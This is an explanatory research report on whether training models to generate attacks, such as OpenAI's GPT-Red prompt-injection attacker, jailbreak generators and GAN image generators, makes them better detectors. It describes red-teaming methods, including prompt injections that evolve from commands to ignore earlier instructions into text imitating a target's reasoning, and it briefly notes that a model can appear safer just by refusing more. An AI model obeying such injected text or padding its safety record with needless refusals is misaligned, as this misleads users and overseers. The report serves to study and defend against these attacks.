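# Does training AI systems to generate attacks make them better at detecting attacks?

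## The question and what would answer it

AI developers sometimes train models to produce the things they want to guard against, such as fake photographs, spam, invented news stories and prompts that trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One argument for building these models is that a system that can make an attack can also spot one.

The argument matters because a model that is good at attacking is dangerous, and its builders need a reason to create it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model built to attack other language models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) justifies the project by saying that the model finds vulnerabilities before release and that its attacks help train the next product to resist them. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders cannot access its malicious skills. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains a similar attacker against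 a series of increasingly tough targets, and its ethics statement likewise argues that strong attackers expose weaknesses "before they cause harm in deployment".

Neither justification is about detection. The everyday claim conflates finding a hole in a system with recognising an attack when it arrives, but these are different skills, and evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second.

### Terms, and three places a benefit could come from

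In this report, an attack is an input or artefact designed to deceive or defeat a system or a person. The attacker (or generator) is the model that produces attacks. A detector labels an input as an attack or as legitimate. A defender is meant to answer safely when attacked, which it can do without labelling anything.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, illustrates the difference with transcripts of prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working. In some transcripts the defending model, GPT-5.6, notes in its reasoning that a file contains a malicious injection. In others the printed turn contains only the answer to the user's question. Both count as successful defence, but only the first kind shows anything like detection.

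Building an attacker may improve a separate detector by giving it more labelled examples to train on. *EVAX* (2026), a system for catching programs that leak data through the inner workings of a processor, works this way. Its generator produces new samples of each known attack type that closely resemble harmless programs, and the designers retrain their detector on the enlarged collection. The generator never has to detect anything, and human experts could in principle write the same samples, though more slowly.

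The gain may also come from shared weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network. If one network, or a copy of it, serves as both attacker and detector, what it learned for attacking is also available for detection. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) did this in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, where they built a detector starting from the saved weights of their news generator, Grover. Only this arrangement fits the everyday claim exactly, because the same system generates and detects the attacks.

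In co-training, an attacker and a detector (or an attacker and a defender) learn in turn or together, each against the other's current version. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) applies this to detecting machine-written text. In the setting with the fewest labelled examples, its co-trained detector reached 99.5% accuracy, against 86.1% for RoBERTa-Base, a standard text classifier. With twice as many examples, the gap was 0.4 percentage points. When the number of examples doubled again, the gap was about four points, although RoBERTa's results in that setting varied widely.

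In practice these sources of benefit overlap. A co-trained detector also sees a steady supply of generated attacks, so its improvement might come from that data alone rather than from competing with the attacker. One way to test this is to compare it with a detector trained against a frozen attacker. Wallace and colleagues made this comparison for defenders and found that those facing an attacker that kept learning improved fastest and ended up most robust. None of the models in that comparison had to label attacks, so the question remains open for detectors.

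The source of any improvement in detection matters to developers in practice. If it comes entirely from the generated attack samples, a developer can train a separate detector on them and delete the attack model. If it comes from shared weights, the detector is itself derived from a model trained to attack, and the developer has to safeguard it accordingly.

### How to measure detection

Most detectors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate, or hit rate, is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a hit rate means very little without the false-positive rate.

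A worked example makes the problem concrete. A detector catches 60% of attacks and gives false alarms on 5% of legitimate inputs. After some attack training it catches 80%, with false alarms on 14.5%. It looks like progress. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to check. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

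d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 5% of the curve lies below −1.64, so z(0.05) is −1.64. If the scores of legitimate inputs form one bell curve and the scores of attacks form another, d' ("d-prime") is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. A d' of 0 means the detector separates attacks from legitimate inputs no better than chance.

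| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 60% | 80% |
| False alarms | 5% | 14.5% |
| z(hits) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(false alarms) | −1.645 | −1.058 |
| d' | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Accuracy when half the inputs are attacks | 77.5% | 82.8% |

The two peaks are as far apart as before. Only the threshold moved, from 1.645 to 1.058 standard deviations above the average legitimate input. (The lookup table in MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates* can be used as a check. It gives a separation of 1.90 for the first pair of rates and 1.88 for 80% and 15%, its nearest entry to the second.) Anyone could have got the same result without an attacker by lowering the old detector's threshold. Plain accuracy still rises by five points in the table, even though the detector has not become better at telling attacks from legitimate inputs.

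Whether the new threshold is an improvement depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, the new threshold catches 20 more attacks and adds about 940 false alarms.

This kind of threshold shift has happened to people. In the browser game Bad News, players gather followers by spreading misinformation and learn six standard techniques for doing so, which is about as close to attack training as a human experiment gets. *Good News about Bad News* reported a randomised trial in which the game changed players' reliability ratings by 0.60 standard deviations, and presented this as clear evidence of a benefit. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) summarises a later re-analysis of that trial that separated discrimination from bias. It found no significant gain in players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones (0.09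 standard deviations), but a marked shift towards distrusting headlines in general, including true ones (0.47).

All but a few of the other trials in their summary that measured both had similar results. Seabrooke and colleagues followed up the most striking exception, an Indian study with about a thousand participants, in a study of 150 people that swapped the headlines shown before and after the game. They found no change in discrimination or bias. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds that the same shift in bias can look like a benefit or like no effect, depending on how believable the test headlines were to begin with. Defenders face a similar problem, since, as OpenAI acknowledges, a model can appear safer just by refusing more requests.

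The d' formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect. The AUROC avoids the formula's assumption. It is the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, both columns of the table correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91. The US standards agency NIST (2025) used AUROC as one measure in a pilot evaluation that had separate tasks for generating text and detecting generated text.

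Even an excellent AUROC can mislead if the test attacks resemble the training attacks too closely. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers to flag malicious prompts from the internal activity of a language model, using 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. On fresh prompts from the same collections the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin left a whole collection out of training and tested on that one, taking each in turn, it dropped to 0.912. Part of the reason is that the collections are easy to recognise: a separate classifier could name the one a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore score well by learning that text formatted like an office email is harmless, and text formatted like a famous jailbreak collection is not. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse.)

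The detector should therefore be tested on held-out attacks, meaning attacks from a source or of a type absent from its training. Attack training increases the risk of testing on familiar attacks, because the attacker's own attacks are the most convenient ones to use. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) illustrates how much the source can matter. A jailbreak detector trained on the output of one small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.95 on output from a larger Qwen model, but 0.52, barely above guessing, on output from Gemma, a model from a different family.

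### The experiment that would settle it

An experiment to answer this question would start with two copies of the same model. Both would train on the same detection data, but only the first would also train to generate attacks, with a reward for each attack that succeeds. The second is the control. Ideally, it would spend as much training on a harmless task as the first spends on attacks, in case extra training of any kind improves a model. Both copies would then be tested on held-out attacks mixed with legitimate inputs, comparing their AUROC and their hit rates at one fixed false-positive rate. If the attack-trained copy consistently scores higher over several training runs, learning to attack made it a better detector.

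A third copy that never learns to attack, but trains on the first copy's attacks as labelled examples, would help interpret the result. If it detects attacks as well as the first copy does, the examples were enough and learning to attack added nothing.

Without the control, the comparison mostly measures how capable the models are. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), models that handle both text and images play a game with a hidden impostor. Skill at playing the impostor correlates strongly with skill at playing the crew who must catch it, and the good catchers are typically large models. Large models are good at many things, so the correlation isn't evidence that deceiving taught them to detect. Research on people has the same gap. In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) had 51 adults lie to and judge one another for cash prizes. The better liars were also the better lie detectors,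 apparently regardless of intelligence, but nobody in the study was trained to lie. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, from the same laboratory, notes that two earlier studies with less interactive tasks found no such link.

OpenAI already has something close to the right pair of models. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and then compared the two on ten data-theft tasks. Both did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones where GPT-5.5 stalled. The comparison measured only attacking. OpenAI could test detection with little extra work by asking both models to label a set of held-out injections. This wouldn't perfectly isolate the effect of attack training, because OpenAI also mixed ordinary training tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve its other abilities.

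There are decent reasons to expect the attack-trained copy to be the better detector. Writing an attack that works takes knowledge of what attacks look like and what gives them away, and a detector needs much the same knowledge. GPT-Red began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later produced text that imitates the target's own private reasoning. Attacks that an early version found against one of its nine training defenders often failed when Wallace and colleagues replayed them on the other eight, which suggests that it had learned each defender's particular weaknesses. In the jailbreak tasks, the training set-up also rejected attacks that did not resemble a plausible user conversation, so the attacker had to learn something about how legitimate requests read. If the weights contain all this knowledge, a few labelled examples might be enough for the model to use it to detect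 attacks.

One reason to doubt that training on attacks improves detection is that an attacker is rewarded for success, never for labelling. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), where a single model plays both attacker and defender, an outside judge model scores each answer from 1 (a safe refusal or redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request), and the attacker's reward is (score − 1) / 4. This reward doesn't depend on telling an attack from a harmless request, and the attacker never has to do so, since everything it writes is meant as an attack. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reported that models of its day could outdo people at producing text and images but fell short of them at judging the same material, and argued that training to generate encourages understanding only where understanding helps. Even when catching deceivers would help a model earn its reward, it may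 not learn to do so well. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to play the crew in another hidden-impostor game. Models rewarded only for playing well had trouble working out who the impostor was until the researchers added a separate training signal for identifying the impostor. That signal also improved the models' own messages, so some skill did transfer, but from judging to producing rather than the other way round.

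## Discriminators in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces fakes, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real examples. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design as a way to build better generators. GANs led image generation for several years, until diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, overtook them in the early 2020s.

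Training a GAN also trains a kind of detector, the discriminator, against a generator that improves throughout training. This makes GANs a good place to look for the effects of co-training an attacker and a detector. They don't test the effects of shared weights, because the discriminator is a separate network that never generates anything and learns about the generator only from the fakes it receives. Even a very accurate discriminator would not be evidence that a system that generates attacks can also detect them.

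### How the two networks train

The generator G takes random noise z and turns it into a sample G(z), such as a picture. The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real samples in the first term and over random noise in the second. The first term is high when D gives real samples scores near 1, and the second is high when D gives fakes scores near 0. A discriminator that scores every sample 0.5 gets V = 2 × log 0.5, or about −1.39. One that scores every real sample 0.9 and every fake 0.1 gets about −0.21. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it, which is why the objective is called minimax.

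Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The discriminator receives a batch of real samples and a batch of fakes, and its weights move a small step in the direction that raises V. The discriminator then stays fixed while the generator's weights move a small step in the direction that lowers V. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one step of each. Training the discriminator to completion every time would take too much computation, and with limited real data, it would start to memorise the real samples.

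Training can go wrong if either the generator or the discriminator gets too far ahead of the other. Early on, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them all with confidence, and the generator gets almost no signal about how to improve. To fix this, Goodfellow and colleagues had the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. If the generator gets too far ahead, it can collapse into making nearly the same output whatever the noise. The discriminator then trains on only a narrow range of fakes, which is a problem for anyone hoping to keep it.

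### What the best possible discriminator learns

Suppose the generator is frozen and the discriminator can take whatever value is best at each point x. Write p_data(x) for the density of real samples at x and p_g(x) for the density of the generator's samples there. The contribution of x to V is then

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

This has the form a log y + b log(1 − y). Its slope is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when a(1 − y) = by, so the maximum is at y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

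D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

For a worked example, the densities are easiest to read as the shares of real images and of generated images that fall in some small region of possible images.

| Share of real images | Share of the generator's images | Optimal D | Ratio of real to generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 20 |

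In the first region, real images are three times as common as fakes, so the discriminator leans towards "real". In the second, real and fake images are equally common, so the discriminator can only guess. If the generator became perfect, every region would look like the second one. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that in theory the game ends there, with the generator reproducing the real data exactly, V equal to −log 4 (the −1.39 above), and the discriminator outputting 0.5 everywhere. Its AUROC would also be 0.5, so in theory successful co-training produces a detector that cannot tell real images from fakes.

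The third region matters most for detection in practice. Few real images fall there, but the generator produces even fewer, so the discriminator assigns images in that region a 95% probability of being real. If a different generator, not used in training, puts 60% of its output there, those fakes also score 0.95. A discriminator trained against that second generator would have scored them 0.02/0.62, or about 0.03. The formula has no term for generators that weren't used in training. It also sets no value for regions that contain neither real data nor output from the training generator, so scores there depend on arbitrary details of the network.

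### Reusing discriminators on deepfake video

In *Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators*, Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues (2021) trained a GAN and used its discriminator on its own as a deepfake detector. Their baseline was MesoNet, a small network designed to detect tampered face videos. They tried several discriminator architectures, datasets and training methods, and then combined discriminators into an ensemble.

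A GAN discriminator didn't work as a deepfake detector on videos from unknown sources, and using an ensemble didn't fix this. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (Passos, Jodas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the discriminator was trained first alone and then alongside the generator. The best accuracy was 92%, for a discriminator from StyleGAN, a well-known generator of faces. This is a best case, because the review lists each study's top result on its most favourable dataset. The datasets included a public deepfake detection challenge, celebrity photographs and StyleGAN's own faces. The review describes accuracy as low on datasets not used in training and concludes that a GAN discriminator is not viable for detecting deepfake videos.

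The third row of the table gives a plausible explanation. A face-swapping program is a different generator from the one the discriminator trained against, so its fakes can fall in regions of the input space that the discriminator learned to classify as real or learned nothing about.

The whole failure can't be attributed to GAN training, though, because ordinary detectors also often fail on new sources. One in the same review scored 96.2% in its main test but 60.3% when it was trained on one collection of videos and tested on another. To isolate the effect of co-training, Aduwala and colleagues would have needed a control with the same architecture and labelled videos but no generator. Their experiment does show that training against a generator did not give the discriminators the general ability to detect fakes that the everyday claim predicts.

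Passos and colleagues also list a GAN-based detector, trained on celebrity faces, that reached 100% accuracy as training reduced the discriminator's loss. If the fakes came from the generator it was trained against, this score is weak evidence that the detector is good, because the generator may just have been producing poor fakes.

### Success against the discriminator's own generator

Real GANs never reach the theoretical end point, so a trained discriminator can usually still detect some of its generator's mistakes. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) uses that ability to filter the generator's output.

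Their method uses the same formula, rearranged to give the ratio of real to generated density as D/(1 − D), so a score of 0.75 means a ratio of 3. It keeps each generated sample with a probability equal to the sample's ratio divided by the largest ratio. If the largest were the 20 in the table, it would keep samples from the three regions with probabilities of 15%, 5% and 100%. With an optimal discriminator, and a generator that covers everything in the real data, the kept samples would have exactly the same distribution as the real data. A cut-off on the score would not achieve this, because it would discard every sample from some regions where real samples occur.

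Azadi and colleagues had to adapt their method to make it work in practice. Nobody can compute the optimal discriminator, so they used the trained one. They estimated the largest ratio from 10,000 samples. In one test, 98.9% of images then had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted, so they shifted all the scores to accept more.

They first tried it on a toy problem, where the real data formed 25 small clusters of points on a grid. Filtering raised the share of generated points close to a cluster from 70% to 90%, without losing any clusters. They then filtered the output of a leading image GAN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which raised its Inception Score from 62.4 to 76.1. This score is higher when a separate classifier can confidently assign each image to a category and when the set of images covers many categories.

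Azadi and colleagues suggest two reasons why a discriminator might contain information that its generator has not learned from it. Training may stop too early, or it may be easier to notice a mismatch with the real data than to produce data without one. The second explanation would favour detectors generally, since it implies that an attacker can leave traces it cannot remove.

This is still a narrow kind of detection, because the discriminator judged only images from the generator it had trained with. Azadi and colleagues also gave it extra training for the ImageNet test, adding a final layer trained on 10,000 of that generator's images and 10,000 real ones. They measured the quality of the images that were kept, but not the false-positive rate for real photographs. However, they mention earlier work that used discriminators to rate the skill of other generators, much as chess ratings compare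 players, so some of what a discriminator learns probably carries over.

*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) names half a dozen sampling methods that followed this technique, and *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) extends the idea from image generation to statistical inference. The 2026 method trains the discriminator for a few more rounds each time the distribution it judges is about to change. This keeps the discriminator matched to the current distribution, as the formula requires.

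A discriminator misses many flaws even in its own generator's images. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, froze trained generators and trained new classifiers from scratch to tell their images from real ones. The classifiers succeeded, although each generator had learned to fool a discriminator. Training the two together had left regular flaws in the images that an ordinary classifier could find.

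Pathak and Dufour also tested whether classifiers generalise across generators. They trained many copies of StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, on the same photographs from different random starting points. A classifier trained on one copy's images did not reliably recognise images from the others. Classifiers trained on images from several copies became extremely accurate on 25 copies not used in their training, and the researchers used 15 training copies in later experiments. A GAN's discriminator is trained on images from many stages of a generator's development, but from only one generator. This suggests that its training images are not varied enough for it to reliably recognise images even from closely related generators.

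They then trained new generators to fool a frozen classifier as well as their own discriminators. The new StyleGAN2 generators did so with no loss of image quality, and those that fooled one classifier with a large standard architecture also fooled others with that architecture that they had not been trained against. But classifiers with a different architecture often still caught them, and classifiers trained on the new images found a new set of shared flaws. Neither the generators nor the classifiers gained a lasting advantage, and a fresh set of labelled images restored detection each time.

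### Old generators as a source of bad examples

Discriminators are also used for anomaly detection, where they train only on normal data and then flag anything unusual. The anomalies are not attacks in the usual sense, because nobody is trying to deceive the detector, but this work shows what a discriminator needs to be useful.

*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses surveillance video of a pedestrian walkway, where the anomalies include bicycles, skateboards and vehicles. The generator learns to reconstruct clean images from slightly noisy ones. It trains only on pedestrians, so it should reconstruct a bicycle less accurately. The discriminator then scores the reconstruction.

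With standard GAN training, this detector's AUROC fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next, and nobody could say in advance when to stop training. Zaheer and colleagues' explanation is that a generator stopped early reconstructs everything poorly, while one trained for too long makes fakes realistic enough to confuse the discriminator. In theory, GAN training ends in this confusion, which is a practical problem for a detector.

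To solve this, the researchers froze the generator and changed the discriminator's task, training it for another 75 steps to separate good reconstructions from bad ones. The good examples were real images and the current generator's reconstructions. Some of the bad examples came from a copy of the generator saved after its first pass through the data, when its reconstructions were still crude. The rest were artificial anomalies, which the researchers made by averaging two of the old generator's reconstructions and running the blurred result through the current generator.

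AUROC on the walkway video rose from 0.929 to 0.981, and performance stopped swinging about. The choice of old generator hardly mattered. The choice of bad examples mattered a great deal:

| Further training of the discriminator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (standard GAN training) | 0.929 |
| Bad examples from the old generator only | 0.951 |
| Artificial anomalies only | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.981 |
| Both, but the anomalies skip the current generator | 0.885 |

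At test time, every image passes through the current generator before the discriminator scores it. Artificial anomalies that skip this step look unlike anything the discriminator scores at test time. As the last row shows, a discriminator trained on them performed worse than one given no further training.

The improvement came from training on labelled examples that closely resembled the real task, after the two networks had stopped competing. In this report's terms, this is training on generated samples, with a generator that was no longer being trained as an easy source of them. Zaheer and colleagues always began the second phase with the co-trained discriminator, so we can't tell whether a new network trained on the same examples would have done as well or would have lacked something the discriminator learned while competing.

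### Discriminators as detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still reuse discriminators, mostly to detect anomalies. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey, treats scoring new data with the discriminator as one of the standard GAN approaches. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which concerns tampering that shows up in a chip's power consumption, also calls this approach common and notes that it is fast enough for real-time use. According to the formula, a discriminator learns where normal data outnumber one generator's output. The usual justification for reusing it, that it implicitly learns what normal data look like, therefore holds only if that generator covers everything abnormal.

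Kailasanathan, Clements and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing*, also design around the problem that one discriminator learns only the boundary against its own generator. They simulated a factory that makes the drug lovastatin and tried to detect small changes in its lactose feed, such as a drop from 20 to 19.7 grams per litre. They trained several GANs, discarded the generators and raised an alarm if any discriminator gave an unusually low or unusually high score. Including high scores is sensible because a discriminator can score an anomaly as more "real" than normal data. Letting any one discriminator raise the alarm means that false alarms can accumulate as discriminators are added, so they report hit rates against false-positive rates across thresholds.

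The instability also persists. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) tested whether a discriminator could help a powered ankle brace recognise movements unlike those in its training. The researchers had to weaken the discriminator, with fewer updates and a lower learning rate, to keep it in balance with the generator. It still did worse than a group of ordinary models whose disagreement was used to flag unfamiliar movements.

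In *CIPHER*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) revived the older idea for fake images. They took the discriminator from ProGAN, a 2018-era face generator, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 15,000 real faces and 15,000 faces from a diffusion model. They tested it on nine collections of fakes, paired in turn with three collections of real photographs, and report an average F1 score of 74.3%, much better than existing detectors. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct.

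| Real photographs in the test | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB-WIKI | 68.3% → 66.0% | 67.6% → 74.3% |
| CelebA-HQ | 68.7% → 45.1% | 67.8% → 50.8% |
| Real Person | 52.7% → 39.7% | 24.8% → 41.7% |

The headline comes from the first row, the most favourable of the three. Fine-tuning raised F1 there but lowered accuracy, which can happen when a detector labels more images fake. The test sets appear to be about half fake, and labelling every image in such a set fake would give an F1 of 66.7%. In the other two rows, the fine-tuned discriminator was wrong more than half the time, and on the last set two of the existing detectors averaged over 75% accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not train a network of the same design from scratch on the same 30,000 faces, so even the good results can't be attributed to ProGAN's adversarial training.

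Most detectors of AI-generated images are purpose-built classifiers rather than reused GAN discriminators. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the dominant approach as training such a classifier on real and generated images, sometimes on top of a large pretrained vision model.

*EVAX*, which trains a processor-security detector on generated attacks, rejects using its GAN's discriminator as the detector. The discriminator learns to separate collected attacks from generated ones, but a detector must separate both kinds from harmless programs, and *EVAX* reports that the discriminator does this badly. The system instead uses the discriminator to select training data. It adds generated attacks that consistently fool the discriminator to the collection on which it retrains the detector.

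## Deepfake detectors trained on generated images

Researchers train deepfake detectors on real photographs mixed with fakes from a generator that has already finished training. The detector is a separate network from the generator, so a good result shows only that the fakes are useful training data, not that learning to generate them makes a network better at detecting them.

### Training on one generator and testing on ten others

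Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested how well a detector trained on fakes from one generator could detect fakes from others. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 720,000 images, half of them real photographs and half fakes from ProGAN. The fakes came from 20 copies of ProGAN, each trained on a different category of photograph and supplying 18,000 images. They then tested the detector on ProGAN and ten other generators, including newer GANs, a program that sharpens low-resolution photographs and a face-swapping tool.

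They scored the detector by average precision, which, like AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. When half the images are fake, guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The detector scored 98.5% on images from StyleGAN and 98.1% on images from GauGAN, which turns rough layouts into pictures. Without retraining, a version of the detector scored 99.1% on images from StyleGAN2, which came out after they had built the detector.

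Much of this success depended on damaging the training images. The researchers blurred each image with a probability of one half and compressed it as a JPEG with the same probability, to imitate how pictures are altered online. Without this step, the score on GauGAN was 67.0%. But the damage also removed useful evidence. The score on sharpened photographs fell from 93.6% to 63.9%, probably because they can be detected only by their fine detail, and the score on face swaps fell from 98.2% to 66.3%. On faces edited in Photoshop, the detector did no better than chance.

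Variety in the training set mattered more than size. The detector averaged 81.3% when trained on two categories of photograph and 91.4% when trained on 16. Each extra category also added another separately trained ProGAN. Given Pathak and Dufour's results with copies of StyleGAN2, the extra generators may have helped as much as the extra subjects.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran four older detectors, whose results bear on whether generation skill matters. Two were trained on fakes from CycleGAN, a GAN that changes the style of a picture, and averaged 77.6% and 73.2%. The other two were trained on the output of AutoGAN, a network that only simulates the flaws CycleGAN leaves behind, and did about as well, averaging 75.5% and 76.5%.

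### Why the detector missed diffusion models

In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested the ProGAN-trained detector on images from newer kinds of generator. The detector labelled nearly every image real. It was therefore still right about more than 99% of real photographs, but it caught only 3.1% of fakes from a latent diffusion model (the design behind Stable Diffusion), 4.7% from another diffusion model and 4.9% from an open version of OpenAI's DALL-E.

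Ojha and colleagues explain that a GAN builds a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which leaves faint regular patterns. They made these patterns visible by averaging the fine detail of 2,000 images from each source and plotting its frequencies. Two of the GANs showed a clear repeating pattern, but the diffusion models did not.

A network trained to separate ProGAN's fakes from real photographs can succeed by checking only for ProGAN's fingerprint, without learning what real photographs have in common. "Real" then becomes what Ojha and colleagues call a sink class, a label for anything without the fingerprint. When they plotted the detector's internal features, ProGAN's fakes formed one tight cluster, while real photographs and diffusion fakes shared another. GAN discriminators have the same problem.

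But Wang, Zhang and colleagues found relatively few of these frequency patterns in ProGAN's own images, so the detector must also rely on traces that an averaged plot doesn't show.

### Features from a model that never generated an image

If training a network on fakes teaches it to look for one fingerprint, a possible fix is to use a network trained for another task and leave its weights unchanged. Ojha and colleagues did this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers describing it and does not generate images. The researchers converted the same ProGAN training images into these lists, then classified new images in two ways. The first method gave each new image the label of the most similar training images. The second trained a single linear layer, with fewer than a thousand weights, on the lists.

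| Detector (all trained on ProGAN images) | StyleGAN | Latent diffusion | Open DALL-E | Average of 19 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fully trained | 69.2% | 51.3% | 52.3% | 64.7% |
| The same, with the best threshold for each test set | 93.1% | 63.2% | 60.1% | 76.3% |
| CLIP, fully trained | 60.6% | 50.7% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| CLIP, frozen, nearest images | 80.8% | 91.3% | 81.5% | 84.3% |
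| CLIP, frozen, linear layer | 82.0% | 94.2% | 86.8% | 81.4% |

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so the second row uses the best threshold for each test set. These thresholds were chosen after testing, which no real user could do. On StyleGAN images, the threshold caused most of the problem, and the detector beats frozen CLIP once it is corrected. On diffusion images, changing the threshold hardly helps, because the detector never learned to distinguish them from real images.

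The third row is the most informative control. It uses the same CLIP network and the same fakes as the last two rows, but training could change all the weights. This lowered accuracy on latent diffusion images from above 90% to chance.

So the knowledge that carried over to new generators came from a model that couldn't generate images, though the fakes were still needed as labelled examples. Ojha and colleagues didn't try freezing an image generator of similar size and using its internal features in the same way. Their result shows that a detector can do without generation skill, but leaves open whether such skill would help.

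Frozen CLIP also has limits. The linear version reached only 66.6% on face swaps and 57.5% on sharpened photographs. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, later tested it with the false-positive rate fixed at 5%. It detected 60% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 but only 21% from Midjourney 5.1, a commercial generator. They suspect that image size explains part of the drop, because the detector was trained on smaller images.

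### Fake faces made without a generator

Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, went further and trained a face-swap detector with no generated images at all. Their program takes one real photograph of a face and makes two copies, a source and a target. It slightly changes the colours or sharpness of one copy, then resizes the source and shifts it a little. Finally it pastes the source face onto the target through a soft-edged mask:

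blended image = source × mask + target × (1 − mask)

The mask assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, so that the first copy dominates inside the face and the second outside it. The result shows the same person with a faint seam, mismatched colours and slightly misplaced features, which are the same traces that face-swapping programs leave.

The researchers trained a standard classifier on real videos from FaceForensics++, a widely used deepfake collection, and on self-blended versions of their frames, but not on the collection's deepfakes. On five other collections, the classifier beat every listed detector trained on actual deepfakes. On Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity face swaps, its AUROC was 0.932, compared with 0.869 for the best of those detectors.

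This comparison is weaker than it looks because the competing detectors also used different networks, and Shiohara and Yamasaki give no score for their own network trained on the actual deepfakes. They did use the same network to compare self-blending with an earlier method that blends two different people's faces. Self-blending raised the average AUROC from 0.666 to 0.785.

The researchers' explanation is that each deepfake program leaves its own flaws, and a detector trained on its output learns those. Self-blended images contain only the flaws that face swaps share. The researchers listed these flaws by studying forged faces, then wrote a short image-editing routine to reproduce them. The detector's training therefore did draw on knowledge of attacks, but people supplied that knowledge, and no model had to be trained to generate deceptive images.

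The method only works for attacks whose flaws are on the list. StyleGAN generates the whole image, so its faces have no seam between a pasted face and its background, and the detector's AUROC on them was just 0.691.

### Detecting images by reconstructing them

Some detectors do use the generator's own weights, which brings them closer to the everyday claim. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, based theirs on the fact that a program can run a diffusion model backwards, from an existing picture to the noise that corresponds to it. The method goes backwards in 20 steps, then forwards again to rebuild the image, and measures how much has changed:

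DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

Here x is the image, I turns it into noise and R rebuilds it from that noise. A diffusion model can produce images like those from other diffusion models, so its rebuilt version of a generated image should be close to the original. It usually can't produce a real photograph as closely, so the rebuilt version is similar but noticeably different. An ordinary classifier then learns to tell generated images from real photographs using images of the difference between each original and its rebuilt version.

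Wang, Bao and colleagues reported 99.9% average accuracy on eight diffusion models after training a detector on fakes from only one. In what looked like a good control, the same type of classifier reached 77.4% on Stable Diffusion 1 when trained on raw images, against 99.7% when trained on difference images. Taken at face value, this would be strong evidence that a generator contains information useful for detection.

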